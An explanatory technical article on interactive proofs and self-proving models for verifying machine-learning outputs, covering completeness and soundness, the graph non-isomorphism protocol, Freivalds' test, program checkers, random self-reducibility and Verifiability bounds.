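# Self-proving models and interactive proofs for verifying machine learning

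## What is an interactive proof, and what about a learned model can be proved?

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between two algorithms in which one, the *prover*, makes a claim and the other, the *verifier*, decides at the end whether to accept it. The prover may have enormous computing power and the verifier has much less, but the verifier's owner needs to trust only the verifier. Cryptographers and complexity theorists developed this idea in the 1980s for mathematical claims. More recently, some of them have applied it to machine learning, where the prover is a trained model or the company selling one.

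Such proofs are useful in machine learning because the usual evidence about a model is its average performance, which doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, so about one in ten of its answers to similar questions is wrong, but he can't tell whether 42 is one of them. He could ask the model for an explanation, but it might give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer or a flawed argument for a right one.

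Someone buying a model has a different problem. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set, meaning examples kept out of training. The buyer can check the 80% by running the model on fresh examples of her own, but it is much harder for her to find out whether 80% is good. The seller has done the job if the best model of this type would reach 81%, but not if it would reach 95%. The obvious way to find out is to train the better model herself, which is the work she wanted to pay someone else to do.

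### Completeness and soundness

The simplest proof is a written one. For example, to prove that some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, the prover sends the values and the verifier plugs them in. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) generalised this by letting the prover and verifier exchange messages and toss coins, with the verifier able to keep its own tosses secret. In this more general setting, the verifier must tolerate a small probability of error.

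Amit and colleagues fit the definition to models as follows. Let $F^*$ be the ground truth, a function that assigns to each input $x$ its correct output. The verifier $V$ receives $x$ and a claimed output $y$, puts a number of questions to a prover $P$, and then accepts or rejects. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness.** There is an *honest prover* $P^*$ such that, for every $x$, $V$ accepts $F^*(x)$ with probability 1 when it interacts with $P^*$.
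- **Soundness.** For every prover $P$, every $x$ and every wrong output $y \neq F^*(x)$, $V$ accepts $y$ with probability at most $s$. The number $s$ is the *soundness error*.

The original definition is slightly looser and lets even the honest prover fail with a tiny probability.

The definition is strong mainly because of the words "for every". The probability in the soundness condition comes from coin tosses during the interaction, not from how typical the input is. A soundness error of 1% therefore applies to Bob's question as much as to any other, even if the prover has the verifier's program and unlimited time, whereas a benchmark error of 1% may fall entirely on the sort of question he cares about. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires trust only in the randomness of the verifier's own coins.

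Rejection is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than acceptance is that it is right. Completeness only guarantees that the verifier accepts correct answers from the honest prover, so the verifier may well reject a correct answer if the model proves it badly.

The verifier must also use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the prover's computation itself and skip the conversation. In the standard definition, the verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the input's length.

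### A proof that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but they are not isomorphic because the hexagon is in one piece. With thousands of points, the difference can be far harder to spot.

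A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming of points that turns one into the other. Proving that they are *not* isomorphic requires ruling out every renaming, and there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them for graphs with 20 points. In 1991 nobody knew of a short written proof that would work for every non-isomorphic pair. There is also no known way for a polynomial-time verifier to decide alone whether two graphs are isomorphic. In *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) reduced the time for graphs with $n$ points to $n^{O(\log n)}$, which still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

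If the verifier can toss coins, though, two messages are enough. The protocol comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. Both parties see the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$, and the prover claims they are not isomorphic.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin $b \in \{0,1\}$, renames the points of $G_b$ at random, and sends the shuffled graph $H$.
2. The prover replies with a guess $b'$, and the verifier accepts if $b' = b$.

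If the claim is true, $H$ is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and an honest prover with enough computing power can always identify which one.

Now suppose the claim is false, and $G_0$ and $G_1$ are both hexagons whose points carry their names in a different order. Six named points can form a hexagon in exactly 60 ways. A random renaming of $G_0$ produces each of the 60 with probability 1/60, and so does a random renaming of $G_1$. Having seen $H$, the prover still faces even odds on the coin:

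$$\Pr[b = 0 \mid H] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same holds for any isomorphic pair, because as many renamings take $G_0$ to $H$ as take $G_1$ to $H$. $H$ therefore contains no information about the coin, and the prover's guess is right with probability one half, however much computing power it has.

An error of one half is too large to be useful, but repetition reduces it quickly. The verifier plays $m$ rounds with fresh coin flips and accepts only if every guess is right. The honest prover never fails a round, so completeness remains perfect. A dishonest prover passes all $m$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-m}$, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for $m = 20$. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all $m$ shuffled graphs at once, which keeps the proof to two messages.

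The all-or-nothing rule depends on an honest prover never failing. An honest prover that succeeded in 90% of rounds would pass 20 in a row only about 12% of the time, so the verifier would instead have to accept when the number of successes reached a threshold.

Proofs of this kind require the verifier to toss coins. If it tossed none, the prover could predict all its questions and write out the answers beforehand, and the result would be an ordinary written proof. In this protocol the coins must also be secret, because a prover that saw $b$ could repeat it. László Babai independently proposed the Arthur–Merlin game, an interactive proof in which the prover (Merlin) sees all the coins of the verifier (Arthur). Surprisingly, Goldwasser and Sipser showed that any claim with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin one, though the protocol may have to change.

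Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, a theorem that Paradise (2026) summarises as IP = PSPACE in *Self-Proving Models*. Weaker systems, called arguments, are sound only against provers that run in feasible time.

### Some terms from learning theory

Suppose a clinic wants to predict a disease from a single blood value, using a rule of the form "ill if the value is above $t$". The patients come from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the blood value and $y$ is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Each cutoff $t$ defines a *hypothesis* $h$, and the set of all these hypotheses is the *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{H}$. The *loss* $L_\mathcal{D}(h)$ is the probability that $h$ misclassifies a patient drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$.

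In *PAC (probably approximately correct) learning*, an algorithm sees random examples and must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a hypothesis whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. Suppose the hypotheses are cutoffs for separating ill patients from healthy ones. If some cutoff separates them perfectly, the problem is *realizable*, and the learner's loss must be at most $\varepsilon$. The *agnostic* setting doesn't assume that a perfect cutoff exists. If the best cutoff errs on 12% of patients, the learner's loss must be at most 12% plus $\varepsilon$. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, credit the basic model to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1968) and Valiant (1984), and the agnostic version to Haussler (1992).

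The *VC dimension* $d$ measures how rich a class is by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A cutoff rule can label one blood value either way, but it can never label the lower of two values ill and the higher one healthy, so cutoffs have $d = 1$. Richer classes need more data, roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable case and $d/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic one.

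The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. If someone picks one of two distributions by a fair coin toss and shows you a single draw from it, your best guess of which one they picked is right with probability one half plus half the distance. In the graph protocol, the shuffles of $G_0$ and of $G_1$ are at distance 0 when the graphs are isomorphic, so the prover can only guess. When the graphs are not isomorphic, the distance is 1 and a strong prover is always right.

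How the parties get their data also matters. *Sample access* gives them random labelled examples, while *query access* lets them choose an input and see its label (a "membership query" in learning theory). If a cutoff among 1,000 equally likely blood values perfectly separates the labels, ten queries can find it by repeated halving. Random examples are enough to find it only once they include the values immediately on either side, which takes on the order of a thousand draws.

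A proof is *doubly efficient* if the honest prover is efficient and the verifier is even more efficient. Jin (2024), in lecture slides on a system by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, allows the prover polynomial time and the verifier time nearly proportional to the input length. The graph protocol is not known to qualify, because its honest prover has to solve graph isomorphism. This is a serious problem for a company that has to run the prover.

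### Three claims about a model

Bob claims that *this output is correct*. The verifier has the question, the answer 42 and a precise definition of a correct answer, but lacks the computing power or ingenuity to find the answer itself. It needs no training data and makes no assumption about where the question came from. Such checks predate language models, and program checkers are an early example. The difficulty is defining correctness precisely, since somebody has to write the verifier for the task and prove it sound. Even then, the worst-case guarantee applies to the verifier, while the rate at which a given model convinces it is an average over inputs, like a benchmark score. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction in earlier work, between guarantees that bound false acceptance for every prover strategy and guarantees about average error over tasks.

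The seller claims that the model is close to the best in its class. The verifier has the model, a description of the class and a modest number of labelled examples, but not enough data to find the best hypothesis itself. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) introduced proofs of such claims in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, under the name *PAC verification*. They note that a general cryptographic proof of correct computation could establish that the seller ran the promised training program, but wouldn't protect the buyer from a seller who fed that program skewed data.

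In the realizable case, the buyer hardly needs a proof. She tests the model on fresh examples and accepts if it errs on at most $\frac{9}{10}\varepsilon$ of them. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice, up to a constant factor, however rich the class is. That factor is large. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 90% confidence, the standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about 60,000 examples, whereas learning a class with a VC dimension of one million would take on the order of 20 million.

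This test no longer works if the class is not guaranteed to contain a perfect hypothesis. The buyer can still measure the model's loss, say 15%, but as Goldwasser and colleagues observe, that could be excellent or very poor for the class. To judge it, she needs to know the loss of the class's best hypothesis, $L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H})$. Even a flawless proof that the model is near the best doesn't help Bob, because it concerns an average over inputs.

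One can also claim that *a distribution, or a score, has a stated property*. Suppose a data broker claims that its records cover at least 100,000 people, all equally often, and a customer draws 100 records at random. If the claim is true, she has about a 5% chance of seeing anyone twice; if there are only 50,000 people, the chance is about 9%. Most likely she sees 100 different people either way. She has only samples, not a description of the distribution they come from. An auditor of a model's test score is in a similar position, able to ask the model some questions but lacking the budget to run the whole test. Chiesa and Gur (2018) studied interactive proofs for distributions, in which the verifier must reject only if the distribution is at least $\varepsilon$ away, in total variation distance, from every distribution with the property. The broker with 50,000 people is at distance one half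 or more, so such a verifier would have to reject its claim, but it might accept the same claim from a broker with 99,999 people.

The buyer's problem contains a claim of this last type. She can measure her model's loss herself, but she needs evidence from the seller that no hypothesis in the class has a loss below some level $\ell$. That is a property of the distribution, $L_\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{H}) \geq \ell$. Chiesa and Gur allow their honest prover to know the distribution completely, while Goldwasser and colleagues want one that needs only a reasonable number of samples. The second requirement fits the seller better, because the seller has also seen only samples.

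## How can an untrusted program be checked on one input?

Bob wants to know whether one answer is right. Computer scientists were already working on this problem in the 1970s, when the untrusted party was an ordinary program that might contain a bug. Their methods need no training data and require the program only to compute its usual function.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

The textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ takes about $n^3$ multiplications, because each of the $n^2$ entries of the product is a sum of $n$ terms. Suppose a program returns a matrix $C$ as the product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether $AB = C$ without computing $AB$. The verifier draws a vector $r$ whose $n$ entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes $Br$, then $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and accepts if the last two are equal. This takes three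 matrix-vector multiplications of about $n^2$ steps each.

For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If $r = (0,1)$, then $Br = (6,8)$ and $A(Br) = (22,50)$, but $Cr = (22,51)$, so the verifier rejects. If $r = (1,0)$, then $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ both equal $(19,43)$, so the verifier accepts. The verifier catches the error with two of the four possible vectors, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

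No wrong product passes more often than this. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, then $D$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$, and the $i$-th entry of $Dr$ is

$$d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}r_k .$$

If every bit except $r_j$ is fixed, changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_{ij}$, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. The verifier therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and $m$ independent trials reduce this bound to $2^{-m}$. A correct product always passes. If the numbers come from a finite field $\mathbb{F}$, such as the integers modulo a prime, the verifier can draw the entries of $r$ from the whole field. It then accepts a wrong product in a single trial with probability at most $1/|\mathbb{F}|$, the bound given in *Maverick* (2026), which describes a system for running language models on untrusted machines.

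The test takes fewer steps than the textbook method, but faster ways to multiply exist, and until November 2026 nobody could rule out one that took barely more than $n^2$ steps. OpenAI then proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches this exponent. For $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{9/4}$ is only ten times $n^2$, while $n^3$ is 10,000 times $n^2$. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) compared ten trials of the test with an ordinary multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic on three kinds of chip, and the time for the test relative to the multiplication fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The test takes relatively longer in the 16-bit format common in training, because the chips' special circuits speed up large square products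 more than the narrow ones in the test.

Matrix products make up most of the computation in a language model, so Freivalds' test can help a customer check that a hired machine did the arithmetic correctly. But a model writing one token at a time for one user multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector, and testing such a product takes about as much work as computing it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor also needs access to the weights or some other proof about them. Bob can't use these checks to find out whether the answer to his algebra question is right, because a machine can run a model faultlessly and still give him a wrong answer.

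### Program checkers

Freivalds' verifier examines only the claimed product. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, studied checkers that may also run the suspect program on other inputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reprint Blum's original definition. Let $f$ be the function that a program $P$ is supposed to compute, and suppose $P$ halts on every input. A checker receives an input $x$ and a confidence parameter $k$, calls $P$ as often as it needs to, and must satisfy two conditions:

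- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x) \neq f(x)$, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong somewhere else, the definition allows the checker to give either output. An output of BUGGY is therefore evidence of a fault somewhere in the program, but the answer on $x$ may still be right.

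The definition so far allows a useless checker, one that contains a second, correct program for $f$ and compares the answers. To exclude this, Blum and Kannan require the checker's running time, not counting the time $P$ spends on its calls, to grow more slowly than the time needed to compute $f$. Often nobody knows how much time that is. Kompella and Adleman then require the checker only to beat the best known method, and call it "fast", in quotation marks. Freivalds' test has counted as fast in the strict sense since November 2026. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergun, Kannan and Kumar point out that the rule also forces the checker to be different from any algorithm for $f$, which makes a programmer less likely to put the same mistake in the checker and the program.

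A checker is the verifier of an interactive proof in which the prover is the program $P$. The verifier can only ask this prover for the value of $f$ on inputs it chooses. This makes completeness harder to achieve, because even an honest prover can't provide other information that would help the verifier. Soundness is easier to achieve because $P$ is fixed, so its answer to one query can't depend on earlier queries.

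The graph protocol can work under these restrictions. Suppose a program for graph isomorphism outputs "no" on $G_0$ and $G_1$. The checker shuffles one of the two graphs, chosen at random, into $H$ as before, and runs the program on $G_0$ and $H$. If the program is correct, it outputs "yes" exactly when $H$ came from $G_0$. If the two graphs are in fact isomorphic, $H$ does not reveal which one was shuffled, so each round exposes the program's error with probability one half. If the original output was "yes", the checker can use further calls to match the points of the two graphs one at a time, and then test the resulting renaming without the program. The honest prover only has to solve graph isomorphism, which is the program's intended task.

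No such checker has been found for some important functions. If a program outputs that a logical formula is satisfiable, the checker can find satisfying values by fixing one variable at a time and calling the program again. But if the output is "unsatisfiable", it isn't clear which other formulas the checker could run the program on to confirm it. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) made such problems checkable, but it had to broaden Blum's definition and assume that a special kind of argument exists.

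### Testing and correcting a linear function

For some functions, calls to a faulty program can also repair its answers. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed this idea for functions whose values at different inputs satisfy a simple equation. Take $f(x) = 7x$ modulo 101. It is linear, meaning that $f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y)$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The *linearity test* draws $x$ and $y$ uniformly at random, runs the program on $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and checks whether

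$$P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y).$$

If this test fails for fewer than 2/9 of all pairs, $P$ agrees with some linear function on most inputs. An example by Don Coppersmith shows that the threshold can't be higher. Let the inputs be the integers modulo $3^m$, and let $P(x)$ be $x/3$ rounded to the nearest integer, modulo $3^{m-1}$. The test fails only if $x$ and $y$ both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens for exactly 2/9 of pairs. Yet $P$ agrees with any given linear function on only three inputs, however large $m$ is.

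A program that computes $8x$ passes the test every time, so a self-tester must also check that $P$ is close to the right linear function. A linear function modulo 101 is determined by its value at 1, so it is enough to confirm that this value is 7 after the correction described next.

Suppose $P$ is right on most inputs but always wrong at $x = 40$, where the correct answer is 78. We can recover the correct answer by drawing a random $r$, running $P$ on $x + r$ and on $r$, and subtracting the second output from the first. If $r = 88$, then $x + r = 27$ modulo 101, and the two calls return $P(27) = 88$ and $P(88) = 10$, which differ by 78.

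Now let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of inputs on which $P$ errs. Since $r$ is uniformly random, $x + r$ is too, whatever $x$ is. Each call therefore errs with probability $\varepsilon$, and

$$\Pr_r\big[P(x+r) - P(r) \neq f(x)\big] \;\le\; \Pr_r\big[P(x+r) \neq f(x+r)\big] + \Pr_r\big[P(r) \neq f(r)\big] = 2\varepsilon .$$

The two calls depend on each other, but the inequality doesn't require independence. The bound holds for every $x$, including inputs on which $P$ itself always fails.

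If $2\varepsilon$ is below one half, repeating the procedure with fresh values of $r$ and taking the majority answer reduces the error further. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, a single corrected answer is wrong at most 10% of the time. The majority of 11 answers is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and the majority of 21, which takes 42 calls to the program, is wrong at most about once in 740,000 times.

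Kompella and Adleman use the same kind of random shift in a checker for modular exponentiation, the computation of $a^b$ modulo $m$ on which RSA encryption relies. Their checker uses the equation $a^b \cdot a^e = a^{b+e}$. For a prime modulus, it first tests that $P$ is right for at least 5/6 of exponents. Then it draws a random $e$ and checks whether $P$'s answers for $b$, $e$ and $b + e$ satisfy the equation, which they won't if only the answer for $b$ is wrong. To test long exponents without computing the powers directly, the checker starts with short ones and uses the answers it has checked to test exponents twice as long.

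This checker needs on the order of $\log\log b$ multiplications, while the computation itself needs on the order of $\log b$. But the checker's constant factors are large. For a 2,048-bit exponent, direct computation takes about 3,000 multiplications. With the repetition counts that Kompella and Adleman specify, the testing stage alone takes more than 10,000 for an error probability of one in a million.

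### Random self-reducibility

Linear functions are one example of *random self-reducibility*. A function $f$ has this property if, for every $x$, one can compute $f(x)$ from the values of $f$ at inputs that are each uniformly random. The inputs may depend on one another, as $r$ and $x + r$ do. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Goldwasser and Micali, who used it to show that certain encryption schemes are as hard to break on average as in the worst case.

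Richard Lipton applied it to the *permanent* of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with all the minus signs changed to plus. For an $n \times n$ matrix $X$, the permanent is a polynomial of degree $n$ in the entries. Work modulo a prime larger than $n + 1$, draw a uniformly random matrix $R$, and consider

$$g(t) = \operatorname{per}(X + tR).$$

This is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so its values at $t = 1, \dots, n+1$ determine it, and $g(0)$ is the permanent of $X$. For each of these values of $t$, the matrix $X + tR$ is uniformly random. If a program errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random matrices, the reconstructed answer is wrong with probability at most $(n+1)\varepsilon$. For a 20 × 20 matrix and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this bound is 21%, low enough for a majority vote over repeated runs to work. At $\varepsilon = 3\%$ the bound is 63%, too high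 to guarantee that a majority vote works. More elaborate methods tolerate higher error rates. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) states a corrector for polynomials that tolerates errors on a quarter of all inputs, provided the field is large compared with the square of the degree.

Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Lipton's reduction shows that this difficulty can't be confined to a few unusual matrices, because a program that did well on random matrices could be turned into a program for all matrices.

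Majority voting doesn't help if the program is usually wrong, but such a program can still be useful if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, start with a program that multiplies random $n \times n$ matrices correctly only a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. They turn it into an algorithm that multiplies any pair of matrices correctly with probability at least 2/3. If the program takes time $T$, the algorithm takes time proportional to $(T + n^2)/\alpha$, so a program that is right once in a hundred tries must be called on the order of 100 times.

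The reduction must change the matrices cheaply between calls. Adding a random column $u$ times a random row $v^\top$ to $A$ does this, because

$$(A + uv^\top)B = AB + u(v^\top B),$$

and subtracting the last term takes only about $n^2$ steps. A random check like Freivalds' can then pick out a correct product from the candidates.

### Which learned models can benefit?

These arguments don't depend on how the program was made, so $P$ can be a neural network. If the target function is linear and the network is right on 95% of uniformly random inputs, 42 calls give an answer that is almost certainly right on any given input. Unlike a self-proving model, the network doesn't have to be trained to prove anything. But the 95% accuracy must be an average over uniformly random inputs, and a benchmark of typical questions doesn't measure that.

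There is at least one such task on which researchers train transformers, the type of network behind language models. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply out random sequences $g_1, \dots, g_n$ of elements of a group, such as the 60 even permutations of five objects. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length from 8 to 128. A less accurate model would be easy to correct. Draw random group elements $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and give the model the sequence

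$$g_1h_1,\quad h_1^{-1}g_2h_2,\quad \dots,\quad h_{n-1}^{-1}g_nh_n .$$

Neighbouring $h$'s cancel, so the product is the original answer times $h_n$. The new sequence is uniformly random. One call is enough, and its error is $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$. But disguising the sequence and undoing the disguise takes about $2n$ multiplications, while computing the answer directly takes $n - 1$.

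Erata and colleagues look for new reductions automatically. Their program, Bitween, evaluates a function at related random points, fits an equation to the values, and tries to verify the equation symbolically. With a fixed menu of points such as $x + r$ and $x - r$, it found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions. When the language model Claude Opus 4.1 could propose other points, the number rose to 64. One of the discoveries is the first known reduction for the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a common component of neural networks. If $p$ stands for $\sigma(x+r)$ and $q$ for $\sigma(r)$, one can write it as

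$$\sigma(x) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} .$$

The identity is exact, but using it to correct a program can magnify small errors. At $x = 0$ and $r = 10$, an error of 0.00001 in the value of $\sigma(x+r)$ changes the result from 0.5 to about 0.45. The $2\varepsilon$ argument also doesn't carry over directly, because if $r$ is uniform on an interval such as $[-10, 10]$, then $x + r$ generally isn't uniform on that interval. Even if the sigmoid is computed reliably, the network's final answer can still be wrong.

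Most tasks that people train models for have no known reduction. Adding random noise to a photograph or a medical record produces something outside the distribution on which the model is accurate, and no equation relates one patient's diagnosis to those of random other patients. Even in algebra, Couteau and colleagues' method for solving systems of linear equations leaves out a tiny fraction of matrices, and they describe removing this exception as the main open problem of their work.

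A more general obstacle is that some exam questions are much harder than the average one. A model may answer nearly all the routine questions and fail on the few that require a new idea. If a function is randomly self-reducible with a few calls that take little compute, its hardest inputs can't be much harder than its average ones. No one knows how to get the answer to a hard exam question by asking the model several random easy ones.

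## What does it mean for a model to prove its own answers?

A program checker has to work with an ordinary program, which can only compute its usual function. The alternative is to train a model to answer a question and then give the verifier evidence for the answer. Amit and colleagues call such a model *self-proving*. They introduced the idea in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

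### A verifier for greatest common divisors

The main example in "Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive integers, which is the largest integer that divides both. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53, because 212 is 4 × 53, 159 is 3 × 53, and 4 and 3 have no common factor above 1.

To prove that $y$ is the GCD of $x_0$ and $x_1$, the prover sends two integers $z_0$ and $z_1$, either of which may be negative. The verifier accepts if $y$ is positive and passes two tests:

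1. $z_0x_0 + z_1x_1 = y$.
2. $y$ divides both $x_0$ and $x_1$.

For the answer 53, the proof is $(1, -1)$. The verifier computes $212 - 159 = 53$ and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Bézout's identity guarantees that such a pair exists for any two positive integers, and the extended Euclidean algorithm finds one. The honest prover runs that algorithm, so the verifier has perfect completeness. The proof need not be unique; $(4, -5)$ also works, because $848 - 795 = 53$.

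Now suppose that a model claims the GCD is 51. Dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8, so the claim fails the second test whatever coefficients the model sends. A claim of 1 is harder to reject, because 1 divides everything. But

$$212z_0 + 159z_1 = 53\,(4z_0 + 3z_1)$$

is always a multiple of 53 and can never equal 1, so this claim always fails the first test.

The same reasoning rules out every wrong answer. Let $g$ be the true GCD. Since $g$ divides $x_0$ and $x_1$, it also divides $z_0x_0 + z_1x_1$, so a positive $y$ that passes the first test is at least $g$. If $y$ also passes the second test, it is a common divisor and therefore at most $g$. Any accepted $y$ must equal $g$, so the soundness error is $s = 0$. The verifier must check that $y$ is positive, because otherwise it would accept $-53$ with the proof $(-1, 1)$.

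The verifier needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, however large the numbers are, while Euclid's algorithm needs more divisions as the numbers grow. For 92 and 78, an example from Paradise's lecture slides, Euclid's algorithm takes five divisions. The answer is 2 and the proof is $(-11, 13)$. The saving is too small to matter in practice, and the GCD is only a test case. The verifier also asks no questions, so this is an ordinary written proof. The definitions below also apply to protocols with many rounds and secret randomness.

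### Correctness and Verifiability

Let $\mu$ be a distribution over inputs and let $P_\theta$ be a model with trained parameters $\theta$. Given an input $x$, the model generates an output $y$, possibly at random. Amit and colleagues call the model *$\alpha$-correct* if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P_\theta(x)}\big[\,y = F^*(x)\,\big] \;\ge\; \alpha ,$$

where $F^*$ is the ground truth. This is ordinary accuracy, like the 90% benchmark score of the model that Bob consulted.

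Now fix a verifier $V$ for $F^*$ with soundness error $s$. After giving its output $y$, the model takes the role of the prover and answers $V$'s questions. Its *Verifiability* is

$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta) \;=\; \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P_\theta(x)}\big[\,V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P_\theta\,\big],$$

and the model is *$\beta$-self-proving* if this probability is at least $\beta$. The probability is over the choice of input, the randomness in the model's outputs and the verifier's coins.

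A model can be highly accurate and still have low Verifiability, because completeness guarantees only that the honest prover can convince the verifier. A model that answers 53 and sends $(1, -2)$ has the right answer, but its proof fails because $212 - 2 \cdot 159 = -106$, not 53. One model that Amit and colleagues trained gave the right GCD for 98.8% of test pairs but proved it for only 60.3%.

Large language models have similar trouble with more complicated protocols. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 100 cases. In each case, a model with access to tools must convince a verifier of a true claim. Some cases use the graph protocol. The soundness error is at most $2^{-23}$, about 1 in 8 million, so a model has almost no chance of passing by luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 cases on average, including 21 of the 40 that require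 several rounds of interaction. Shu and colleagues found that about 44% of its failures on those 40 involved mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools.

The prompt also affected the results. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 9 of the 40 multi-round cases with the standard prompt. It passed 14 when the prompt added practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission. With hints about how each problem was constructed, it passed 22. A Verifiability score therefore depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model.

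### Guarantees for every input and on average

Because soundness holds for every input and every prover, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to Bob's question *and* the verifier accepts it is at most $s$, even if someone has trained the model to deceive.

Verifiability is only an average over $\mu$. A model with 96% Verifiability may fail on the same 4% of inputs every time, and Bob's question may be one of them. If the inputs come from a different distribution, he can't conclude anything from the 96%. For example, a model trained on integers up to 10,000 may fail to prove any answer about twelve-digit integers.

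But Bob can see this failure, because the verifier rejects. An ordinary model given inputs unlike its training data may keep producing plausible wrong answers with no sign that anything has changed. With a sound verifier, such inputs lead to more rejections, while the chance of accepting a wrong answer on any one input stays below $s$.

Requiring success only on average also makes it worthwhile to train a model when an honest prover already exists. Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, note that the honest prover must handle every input, including the hardest, while the model needs to handle only inputs drawn from $\mu$. Once trained, the model may therefore need less computation than the honest prover.

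### How reliable is an accepted answer?

If a model often convinces a sound verifier, it must often be right. Let $c$ be the model's correctness. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability at most $c$ overall, because the model must first give one, and it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$. So

$$\beta \;\le\; \Pr[\text{accept}] \;=\; \Pr[\text{accept, right}] + \Pr[\text{accept, wrong}] \;\le\; c + s ,$$

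and therefore $c \ge \beta - s$. A $\beta$-self-proving model is at least $(\beta - s)$-correct.

This makes it possible to measure a model's accuracy without an answer key, because the definition of Verifiability doesn't involve the ground truth. Running the model and the verifier on random inputs and counting the acceptances is enough. If the Bézout verifier accepts 960 out of 1,000 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the Verifiability is at least 92%. Since $s = 0$, the model's accuracy is at least 92% too.

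A user may care more about how often an *accepted* answer is wrong. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{accept}] \;=\; \frac{\Pr[\text{wrong and accept}]}{\Pr[\text{accept}]} \;\le\; \frac{s}{\beta}.$$

These bounds are weak when $s$ is close to $\beta$. Take $s = 1/3$, which the usual definition of an interactive proof allows, and $\beta = 0.4$. The bounds then guarantee only that the model is right at least about 7% of the time and that at most about 83% of its accepted answers are wrong. The true worst case is almost as bad. Suppose the model is right on 10% of inputs and always proves those answers, while the verifier accepts its wrong answers on the other 90% with probability 1/3. Its Verifiability is $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$, and three quarters of the accepted answers are wrong.

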